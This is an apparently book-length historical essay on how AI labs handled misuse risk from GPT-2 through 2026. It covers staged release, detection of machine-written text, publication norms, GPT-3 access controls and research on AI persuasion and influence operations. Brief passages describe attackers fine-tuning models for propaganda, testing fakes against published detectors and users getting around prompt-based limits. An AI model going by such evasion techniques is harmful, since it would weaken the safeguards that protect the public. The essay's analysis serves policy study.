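| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Large sets of sample texts from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release so far, and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector and more results from partners |

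OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later corrected them.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release and also began to share the two largest models privately with AI and security researchers, much like the "selective sharing" the 2018 report had imagined. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's output, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied whether extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output.

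Before each release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from a model of that size, how much human help this took, how soon others would publish something similar, and how many people wanted the model for good purposes. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change its plan to release the last model.

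### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI and its partners described most of the evidence in a joint technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), which sorted possible attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill and few resources, who might act from ideology or curiosity. The middle tier was people who could program moderately well and might build something to sell, such as a spam tool. The top tier was advanced persistent threats, a security term for skilled, well-funded groups that have long-term aims and often work for a state.

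OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of harbouring malicious users. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but almost none acting on the idea. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and the participants seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage had prompted it. OpenAI found no clear evidence that anyone was sharing malicious code, and no large-scale misuse.

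This monitoring was most informative about the attackers who could do the least harm. It was good at detecting amateurs who boasted, and it might have detected a spam tool on sale. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it would not detect a state agency that had quietly started using the model, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. About 66 per cent found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible. For hand-picked stories from the two larger models, about 75 per cent did, which was statistically similar to the result for real New York Times articles. OpenAI had earlier reported a wider gap from the same collaboration, with 72 per cent of one group of readers finding the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83 per cent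 for the real ones.

Hand-picking the texts inflates these figures, but it was deliberate. OpenAI said it was meant to simulate someone running a disinformation campaign, who would also discard bad drafts, such as those describing fires under water. The studies therefore give a fair idea of how convincing GPT-2 could be with an editor. They give little indication of how much work it would save, which was the original worry, because someone who has to read many bad drafts to find a good one might do just as well writing the article themselves. The choice of text also mattered a good deal. One story from the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than both the real article and the full model's stories.

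The figures measure credibility. A reader who finds an article credible may not change an opinion or share the article, and may not have considered who wrote it. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) therefore described the result imprecisely when it reported that readers took the AI-written stories for genuine news nearly as often as New York Times stories.

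In a later survey by the Cornell researchers, texts from the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, those from the 774-million model 6.72 and those from the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to publish the full model. This reasoning makes sense for judging how much harm the last release would add, since the 774-million model was already public. It also shows a weakness of staged release, because a developer who compares each version only with the previous one can greatly increase the total risk through steps that each look harmless.

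The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each position, which showed that such misuse was possible, at least for skilled researchers with access to the model. It is less clear whether extremists would take the trouble, since a shortage of written material has not been their main difficulty. The researchers also did not measure whether the texts would persuade anyone.

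If software could reliably recognise the output of a language model, platforms could simply filter it out. How hard this is depends on how the program chooses each word. It may draw from the whole vocabulary in proportion to the model's probabilities, which now and then produces an odd word, or it may draw only from the forty likeliest words, which gives smoother but less varied text. Solaiman and colleagues reported results for a simple detector that looked at the frequency of words and word pairs:

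| How the program chose words | Detection accuracy, 124-million model | Detection accuracy, 1.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole vocabulary | 88% | 74% |
| From the forty likeliest words | 97% | 93% |

A detector that guessed at random would be right 50 per cent of the time. Larger models' output was harder to detect, and a propagandist could make detection harder still by adjusting the model's settings. In November OpenAI published a better detector, built by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa, which recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output.

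A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time is not accurate enough for a platform to rely on. Suppose a site uses one to check 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by a machine. If the detector is equally accurate on both kinds of post, it catches 95 of the machine's posts but also flags 495 that people wrote. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent. The tests were also easier than real use, because the researchers knew which model had produced the text, whereas an attacker could fine-tune the model or try out drafts on the published detector until one passed.

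### Hype, openness and replication

CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine learning researchers saw the announcement as a bid for attention that damaged their tradition of openness. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed it, even if they did not think GPT-2 was especially risky.

Packt Hub collected some of the first reactions on Twitter. Mark Riedl, who studies automated storytelling, called the affair a "win-win-win" for OpenAI. He said it had done good work, made the work look more important by withholding it, and could talk about saving the world. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, complained that OpenAI was spreading fear, obstructing science, and ignoring other groups working on similar models.

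OpenAI got publicity from the staged release, but it is hard to say how much it wanted it. Even if it did want the attention, delaying the release could still have been right. If the forum discussions began with the press coverage, the publicity did measurable harm by making people with bad intentions aware of a tool they might otherwise have missed.

The complaint about openness is more serious. Researchers who cannot run a model cannot check its makers' claims about it or easily study defences. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made the case for release because that side had received little careful thought, but it did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have published. The post started from the 2018 report's advice to involve more kinds of experts, so both critics and defenders of OpenAI's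 decision could appeal to that report. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* opposed release and rejected the reassuring comparison with Photoshop. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI had partly met this objection in May by letting anyone download hundreds of thousands of texts generated by the full model, which could be used to train a detector. But outside researchers could not use a fixed collection of texts to study what happens when an attacker fine-tunes the model, and Cohen was right that they needed the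 model itself for that.

He had acted on his opinion by making an open version of GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was not very useful for work that others could easily reproduce.

When OpenAI wrote its August update, none of the groups replicating GPT-2 had yet published a full-size model. Hugging Face decided against releasing the large version. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built GROVER, a similar model for writing news, to study how to detect such text. They found that readers could consider its articles more plausible than propaganda by human writers, and they at first withheld the large versions. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced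 that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. According to CSET, he talked with OpenAI and other researchers, changed his mind and kept his work private.

For about six months, a handful of groups that could have published a full-sized copy of GPT-2 did not, although nobody had the power to stop them. The easy replication of the model therefore does not show that the norm failed. But such restraint was fragile, since Cohen's decision to publish was enough to end it. Critics could fairly say that withholding the model gained only a little time, though by the same reasoning it delayed open research only briefly.

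OpenAI's main reply, which Clark gave to MIT Technology Review, was that if the field ever managed to build AGI, it would need many historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating some. This matters for the supposed turn of 2023 because the best-known precaution against misuse of an existing model was partly practice for AGI. Peter Eckersley, who had also co-written the 2018 report and was by then at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups that included OpenAI, called the release a useful experiment. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded its intent but doubted that it had needed so much fanfare.

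Despite her doubts, Huyen expected later developers to see staged release as an option. The broader practice of holding models back did spread. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through an online service, and in 2026 leading laboratories are again withholding their strongest models.

### Whether the caution was needless

In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This does not prove that the critics were right to call the company's worries unfounded.

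The nine months of staged release cannot prove much. For most of that time the public had only the smaller models, so one would expect no misuse either if GPT-2 was harmless or if withholding the larger models had worked. The monitoring could not detect the most capable attackers. Organised misuse also takes time, because people have to hear of the tool, learn to run it and build an operation around it.

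Anyone could download the full model from November 2019 onward, and no major disinformation campaign is known to have depended on it. It seems fair to say that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, and that those who said otherwise in February 2019 were mistaken about this model.

OpenAI had reason to delay publishing the full GPT-2 model. It did not know how other people would use the model, and it would not be able to recall the file once thousands of people had copied it. A drug company that tests a medicine on a few patients before selling it has not wasted its time if the medicine proves safe. The staged release delayed the full model by nine months, and in that time researchers learned more about the credibility and detection of machine-written text.

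If a lack of observed misuse never counts as evidence of safety, a developer can withhold a model forever and keep a commercial advantage. OpenAI avoided this by releasing the next version of GPT-2 whenever it found no serious harm from the last. It was less clear about how much misuse would have made it stop the releases.

### Cheap disinformation since 2023

In 2019, people feared that machines would write text that could influence readers, and that propagandists would be able to flood public debate with it because it cost almost nothing to produce. Evidence since 2023 supports the first prediction more strongly than people expected at the time, but the second has held up poorly.

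Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared current models with skilled persuaders who had money at stake. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or a model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give to Save the Children.

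The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once and included many factual claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues made a model write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from producing a lot of text quickly. OpenAI had feared the same ability in GPT-2, but its concern was thousands of fake posts rather than a single conversation.

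Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report similar results in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, language models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven they tested, and xAI's Grok was the least.

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study and had a reason to read what the other side wrote, whereas in real life people scroll past. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had a normal chatbot and then a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert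 arguments shifted views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation shifted them by 21.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. This is reasonable for topics that people seldom raise. It is less reassuring when a company or government controls a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because a shift of one percentage point can decide a close election. That would differ from the misuse OpenAI described in 2019, which was by outsiders who obtained the model.

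Actual influence operations have used language models for several years. Much of what is known about them comes from OpenAI, which bans their accounts and rates each operation on a six-category scale by how far its messages spread. According to The Decoder, no operation in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, rated above Category 2. The operations included a Russian network that posted political comments on Telegram and a Chinese network that praised China and attacked its critics. They replied to their own posts to look popular.

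Later operations have had mixed results. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reports that a Russia-linked campaign in Argentina placed some of its articles on regional news sites, which put it at the low end of Category 4, although most of its Facebook pages had only a few hundred followers. In February 2026, OpenAI described posts that operators had generated in a single batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, so the use of AI did not seem to decide the outcome. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably in China, that had produced comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, among other things. A related effort, which spread false claims about ChatGPT, stayed in Category 1 with little or no visible engagement.

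The most successful case so far relied least on machine-written text. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America that worked through an invented think tank. OpenAI placed it in Category 5, higher than any operation it had previously disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to fake some leaked documents, but Antoniuk (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the think tank's published work was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. An Iranian operation in OpenAI's report was closer to what people had feared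 in 2019. It placed almost 100 articles with news outlets under the names of invented journalists.

OpenAI can see only its own customers, so these reports would miss a careful propagandist, who would use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run in private. Views and shares are also a poor measure of whether people changed their minds. Still, if superhuman persuasion were already deciding elections, somebody would probably have noticed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of it outside the laboratory and found none. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be the harder part.

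People now use language models for every misuse on OpenAI's February 2019 list. The economic argument has held up less well for propaganda than for fraud. A phishing message goes straight to its victim, but a propagandist also needs an attentive audience that trusts the source. Generating text provides neither attention nor trust, and the Russian operators got both by hiring real people.

### GPT-2 and the 2023 pattern

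Misuse was the main reason for withholding GPT-2, although OpenAI also worried about biased language, which can do harm without anyone intending it.

GPT-2 was a general-purpose model, though only weakly so by later standards. Its release differs from the older AGI proposals and the 2018 report because a developer had a general-purpose model, could not list its uses, and restricted access to it for that reason. The concern that people might misuse such a model is therefore at least four years older than the 2023 proposals.

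The worry about GPT-2 included mass harm only in a mild sense, and nobody suggested that the model might help to kill large numbers of people. "At scale" referred to the number of messages, and the harms OpenAI had in mind were deception, abuse and the public's loss of trust in what it read.

The restraint was voluntary throughout, and OpenAI did not ask for binding or international rules on developers. It did want governments to track the spread of AI and measure how capable the systems were becoming. In a footnote, it suggested that politicians might consider penalties for misuse, which would have fallen on the people who misused a model, not on the company that released it.

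## From publication norms to controlled access, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI released GPT-2 on its own judgement, and its decision gave other laboratories with risky models no general rule to follow. From 2019 several researchers tried to work out such rules, mostly assuming that a laboratory must either publish a model or withhold it. In 2020 OpenAI did neither with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. It kept the model on its own computers and let customers use it over the internet. This started a different discussion about who may use a model and for what.

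### Rules for publishing research

Shortly before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, the law professor Crootof (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that the field needed shared publication rules whether or not that model was dangerous. Crootof listed ten things to consider, such as how likely a harm is and how many people it would affect. The list also includes questions that are easy to forget, such as whether the victims would ever learn who had harmed them and what the world would lose if nobody published the work.

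Because a laboratory can publish withheld work later but cannot take back what it has published, caution alone would favour withholding anything that might do harm. Crootof thought so strict a rule would paralyse useful research. Companies might also exaggerate a danger to protect a trade secret. Crootof wanted them to explain what a withheld system could do and why they were withholding it, so that others could criticise bad excuses. That is hard in practice, because the company is withholding the best evidence of the danger, which is the system itself.

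Crootof left open who should decide, with candidates ranging from researchers to an international organisation. The law could help by making people liable for harm, or funders could attach conditions to their grants.

Rules were hard to agree on because people disagreed about several questions. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, distinguished three. The first is how large the risks are, including the risk that secrecy gives a few rich laboratories and countries control of AI. The second is whether withholding a result helps if somebody else will soon publish it. The third is how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects them soon may want to practise caution on a harmless model, as Jack Clark argued about GPT-2 and AGI.

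Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that most laboratories already withheld something needed to run or copy their systems, often for commercial reasons. A laboratory can vary what it releases, when, and to whom. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), gives two reasons for openness: it spreads the benefits of research, and it lets scientists check and build on each other's work. A restriction can limit one of these benefits without limiting the other. For example, if only accredited researchers can get a model, they can still check its makers' claims, but few other people benefit from it.

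The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) set out the most detailed rules, which came from two years of meetings with researchers and other interested groups. It asked researchers to describe the likely consequences of their work and to report how much computing power it had taken, which indicates what an attacker would need to copy it. It asked heads of laboratories to raise possible harms early in a project and to praise people who pointed them out. Conferences were to check that authors had thought about consequences, and a separate panel with a wider range of expertise would decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish without changes.

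The reason for a separate panel is that authors would stop admitting risks if reviewers rejected their papers for doing so. The Partnership on AI also saw that a frank list of possible misuses could guide criminals, and suggested that authors might give the list to reviewers but leave it out of the published paper.

After scientists engineered the ferret flu that had worried Wilson, an American advisory board recommended cutting parts of the research before publication. The board reversed itself when it saw a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether the scientists would have followed its advice. Despite this discouraging precedent from biology, the Partnership on AI thought a similar body for AI was worth exploring.

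A larger difficulty was that much AI research reaches the public as code, blog posts or products. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that the line between publishing research and releasing a product was often unclear. Rejecting papers gives conferences no control over what companies sell, and OpenAI had already been selling access to GPT-3 for months when these recommendations appeared.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

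Publishing dangerous research can also help people defend against it, and OpenAI's critics had relied heavily on this argument. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noticed that both sides had borrowed their ideas from computer security. There, someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker, allows time for a repair and then publishes the flaw. OpenAI had called staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the name for this practice. Aaron Gokaslan, who had replicated GPT-2 with Vanya Cohen, objected that software makers often get only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, also cited computer security to justify publishing his team's language model at once.

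Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether these habits suit AI. They considered only deliberate misuse, not accidents or structural risk. They also left out the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so research that fails their test may still be worth publishing.

A publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway, for example by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. Their ability to use it depends on whether they read and understand research, and on how much more they need before they can do harm. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, since a forger can test fakes on a published detector.

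The people who gain most from published research are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Of the attackers OpenAI had considered for GPT-2, a spam business with a competent programmer had the most to gain, because a state agency might have trained its own model and many amateurs could not have run one. Who falls in the zone also depends on what researchers publish. A new idea helps skilled groups that had nearly found it, published code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps anyone who cannot afford the computing power to train one.

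Defenders gain from a publication if it tells them something new or prompts more people to look for a remedy. But a remedy has to exist, and it has to be cheap enough to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples differ most on these two points:

| Published knowledge | Possible defence | How the defence spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A repair, often ready within weeks | Automatic updates |
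| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | A different system of locks | Locksmiths change the locks, building by building |
| How to imitate a person's voice | Distrust of familiar voices, or software that checks calls | People change their habits, or somebody monitors their calls |
| How to enrich uranium | None that is adequate | It cannot |

AI misuse often resembles the voice example because AI automates things that people normally do, so its misuse exploits habits people rely on when dealing with one another. The fraudsters who imitated a chief executive in 2019 relied on people recognising each other by voice, a habit that no update can fix and few people would want to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe were also doubtful about simply warning the public that text may be fake, because people might then distrust true information as well.

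They did not expect detectors to solve the problem either. The makers of GROVER, the news-writing model, had tried filtering out the articles that their detector recognised, but the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Checking phone calls for cloned voices might also mean listening to everybody's calls and raising false alarms about ordinary ones.

The defenders are often large companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could probably make the discovery themselves, so they learn less from publication than a small group of criminals would. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not estimate the fraction, and two people could apply their framework to the same paper and reach opposite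 conclusions.

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is weakest on research that somebody else is about to publish. They told researchers to disregard that prospect and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every laboratory could excuse itself by pointing to the others. But a laboratory that withholds research alone gives up the benefits of openness and may protect nobody, as OpenAI found when Cohen and Gokaslan published their copy of GPT-2. The advice works much better if the other laboratories have agreed to follow it or a government makes them.

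### GPT-3 as a service

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Users no longer had to fine-tune the model for each new task. They could put a few examples in the prompt, the text they gave the model, and it would continue the pattern. In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sent text to OpenAI's computers and got the model's continuation back, but the customer never received the model itself.

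The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that OpenAI, which had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse, now wanted to sell one. The first two months were a free trial for a limited group. OpenAI (2020) said the service would help pay for research, let small businesses use a model that was too expensive for them to run, and allow OpenAI to respond to misuse, which is very difficult once a model is public. The commercial and protective reasons both favored the service, so the decision reveals little about how much OpenAI cared about each.

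OpenAI vetted people who asked for access to the service and reviewed each customer-built application before the public could use it. Reviewers asked who the users would be, how the developer would deal with misuse and how open-ended the application was. OpenAI considered an application much easier to misuse if it wrote unlimited text on any subject than if it kept to a single topic or had a person check its output.

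After an application went live, OpenAI could watch how people used it and cut off anyone who used it for harassment, spam or deception. It could also begin with strict rules and relax them as it learned more. With GPT-2, OpenAI had needed to predict misuse before each release.

### The argument for structured access

People can copy and inspect a trained model if they have its file, but they can also use the model without seeing the file. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) used this distinction to make a general argument for services like GPT-3's. Structured access resembles the central access licensing that the 2018 report had left for further research.

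Withholding part of the information works well for facts, as when a government reveals how many warheads it has but not where they are. It works badly for instructions and software, because no portion of them permits only the good uses. Shevlane gave the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about its offensive replies. Users who found a substitute for the missing code had the whole chatbot, and the rest could not use it at all. Shevlane counted GPT-2's staged release as the same kind of partial disclosure, since the smaller models were worse at everything, not only at writing fake news.

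Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls limit what people do with a system. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical texts from the training data, or leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who want diagnoses. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around these limits, including those built into the model, by retraining it or building a copy.

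Shevlane described how a customer might use GPT-3 to build a chatbot that discusses only mathematics. The customer's program puts a few sample exchanges before each real question. In one of them, the chatbot declines to answer a question about politics, and GPT-3 usually continues in the same way. OpenAI can see these samples and would notice if the customer removed them. Users have since found many ways around such limits, but a provider can change the rules when it discovers a new one.

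A model that runs on the user's own computer is much harder to control. Engineers had proposed making models that stop working properly if anyone alters their parameters, or that need a secret key. Shevlane called this an uphill struggle and regarded online services as the natural way to provide structured access.

Controlled access was used outside AI too. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests, because their machines could also help somebody build a biological weapon. Shevlane wanted controlled access to prevent harm whether or not the user intended it.

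### Experiments with GPT-3

The first studies of GPT-3's potential for misuse depended on access that OpenAI granted. The Middlebury researchers who had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts now tested its successor. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) reports that GPT-2 had needed ten to twelve hours of extra training to imitate one type of extremist writing and could then produce little else. GPT-3 needed only a short prompt and could switch between ideologies, formats and even languages.

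McGuffie and Newhouse used the first or second text that GPT-3 produced, which makes their examples more representative than the hand-picked stories in the Cornell studies of GPT-2. But they judged the texts themselves, so their work shows that propaganda had become easier to produce, but not that it would recruit anyone. They considered OpenAI's precautions strong and worried more about copies of the model without such safeguards. They wanted governments and others to invest in social norms, public policy and education before those copies arrived.

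CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) tested GPT-3 on six tasks that disinformation campaigns commonly involve:

| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story that fits a given worldview, from a headline | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
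| Manipulation | A new version of a news article, from a different viewpoint | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Seeding | New stories that could start a conspiracy theory | Easily imitated the style, with unknown effect on readers |
| Wedging | Messages that divide groups, for example by race or religion | Credible within minutes, with a human partner |
| Persuasion | Messages meant to change opinions on foreign policy | Changed some opinions, with a human partner |

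For the last task, the researchers had GPT-3 write arguments for and against sanctions on China and the withdrawal from Afghanistan. They showed the best ones to Americans, who rated them and gave their own opinions on the issues. *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (Dunhill, 2021) reports 1,171 participants. Participants found the arguments at least somewhat convincing 63 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of the time when they already agreed with them. After people read five short messages against sanctions on China, the share opposed to sanctions doubled.

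A doubling may start from a small share, so it does not mean that most readers changed their minds. The participants also answered soon after reading messages that a person had selected. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) later made a more useful comparison, finding that GPT-3's propaganda persuaded people nearly as well as real propaganda from Iran or Russia. This suggests the model could replace some propaganda writers, but real propaganda may have little effect outside an experiment.

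CSET expected GPT-3 to assist human propagandists more than replace them. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted CSET's conclusion that no existing system could take over all the work of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had interfered in the 2016 American election. CSET also thought China and Russia could probably train a model like GPT-3 themselves. It therefore recommended acting against the fake accounts that spread propaganda instead of trying to identify machine-written text. If CSET was right about China and Russia, controlled access mainly hinders groups without state backing.

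Two large surveys of the risks from general-purpose models appeared in 2021. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model". Their chapter on misuse predicted that such models would make harmful content cheaper to produce, more convincing and easier to adapt to its victims, although they might also help detect it. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, reviewed 21 risks in six groups. One group was malicious use, which covered disinformation, fraud, harmful computer code, and surveillance and censorship. The other groups mostly covered unintended harm, such as discrimination and false information. By 2021, misuse of general-purpose models was a regular topic in AI ethics research, as one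 concern among several.

### The misuse OpenAI found

Customers used GPT-3 on OpenAI's computers, so the company could compare the misuse it had feared with what people did. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups who tried to misuse GPT-3. Its first author was Miles Brundage, who had led the 2018 report. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found misuse that it had not expected or had thought would be rare, such as advertisements for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

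OpenAI initially limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles. A trial with longer texts showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading material were the greater danger. It also admitted that it had sometimes reacted slowly because it had no clear policy for the kind of misuse involved.

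This is better evidence than monitoring internet forums had provided for GPT-2, because OpenAI could see the misuse itself and not just people discussing it. But it covers only the misuse OpenAI caught. A seller of dubious medicines who sends thousands of similar advertisements is easier to notice than a propagandist who asks for a few well-written posts a day, so disinformation may have been more common than it looked. OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on such incidents, which would have let outsiders judge for themselves.

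In June 2022 Cohere and AI21 Labs, which also sold access to language models, joined OpenAI in publishing common rules. AI21 had earlier followed OpenAI's example by releasing a model no larger than the version of GPT-2 then available. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) recommends that providers forbid uses such as spam and fraud, and enforce this by approving applications, filtering content, limiting how much each customer can generate and watching for unusual activity. It also recommends that they document their models' weaknesses and publish what they learn about misuse.

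Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the document. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's centre for research on foundation models, called it a first step and said the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. The three sellers that wrote the document had set rules for themselves, with no outside inspector and no penalty for breaking them. But they had turned one company's practices into a standard that others could adopt and a regulator could later make compulsory.

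### Power, scrutiny and open weights

Participants in the 2017 Oxford workshop had already warned that central control of AI would concentrate power. A company that decides who may use a powerful model can favour its partners, exclude competitors or forbid uses that merely embarrass it. Shevlane gave three replies to this concern.

Governments could regulate the providers, as they ban shops from selling alcohol to children, or an independent body could run a shared service for many developers' models. Shevlane also argued that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives them no say in how others use it, so a community that wants to set common rules needs some control over access. Finally, he argued that open technology does not always help the weak, since an employee, for example, cannot simply start using AI surveillance on the boss.

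The surveillance example is well chosen, but it does not cover every use. A small company or a dissident may gain a good deal from a language model that nobody can switch off. The reply about regulation is stronger, but it depended on rules that no government had yet made for these services, so in 2022 the companies still decided for themselves.

Controlled access also limits outside scrutiny. A researcher who can only send prompts to a model cannot examine its parameters or find out what an attacker could achieve by retraining it, and the provider can end the research by closing the account. Shevlane suggested that researchers could send the provider a program that analyses the model and get the results back, or that trusted researchers could have deeper access, though the provider would still choose whom to trust. By September 2020 tens of thousands of people had applied to OpenAI's academic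 programme, which was starting with very few researchers and gave priority to work on fairness and representation rather than misuse.

The most practical objection is that controlling access to one model achieves little once people can download another as good. McGuffie and Newhouse had worried about copies of GPT-3, and these soon appeared. Connor Leahy, who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released open-weight language models from 2021. In July 2022 an international group of researchers published BLOOM, which was about the same size as GPT-3. Anyone could download it, and its licence forbade various harmful uses, but nobody could monitor its use. OpenAI had kept control of GPT-3 for about two years before the public could download a model as large.

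Two years is longer than the six months it took somebody to publish a copy of GPT-2, and OpenAI learned a lot about misuse in those two years. But access control can only delay the spread of an ability unless every developer who reaches it also restricts access. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice has the same weakness, which gives people who care about misuse a reason to want common rules.

Experts on the subject mostly accepted the controls by the spring of 2023. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 51 replied. Nobody disagreed that companies should screen their customers, and 98 per cent agreed that they should monitor how people use their systems. The same share wanted an internal review before publication, so the older concern about publishing remained. More respondents,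 13.7 per cent, opposed a rule against unsafe open-sourcing. Schuett and colleagues chose specialists in AGI safety and governance, and AI researchers in general might have been less willing to support restrictions.

That disagreement has continued. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) argue that the practices and benefits of open-source software do not fully carry over to AI, much as Shevlane and Dafoe had argued about software security. At the meetings that informed *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), participants mostly favoured openness but disagreed over whether it should be compulsory or conditional.

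### Restricted models in 2026

Controlled access has since become more selective. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software first. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, also from 2026, relaxes some limits on security work for users who have verified their identity. Both arrangements suit software security, the field where Shevlane and Dafoe thought knowledge most favours defenders. A software company that learns of a flaw early can send a fix to all its customers, but a head start would help much less against cloned voices.

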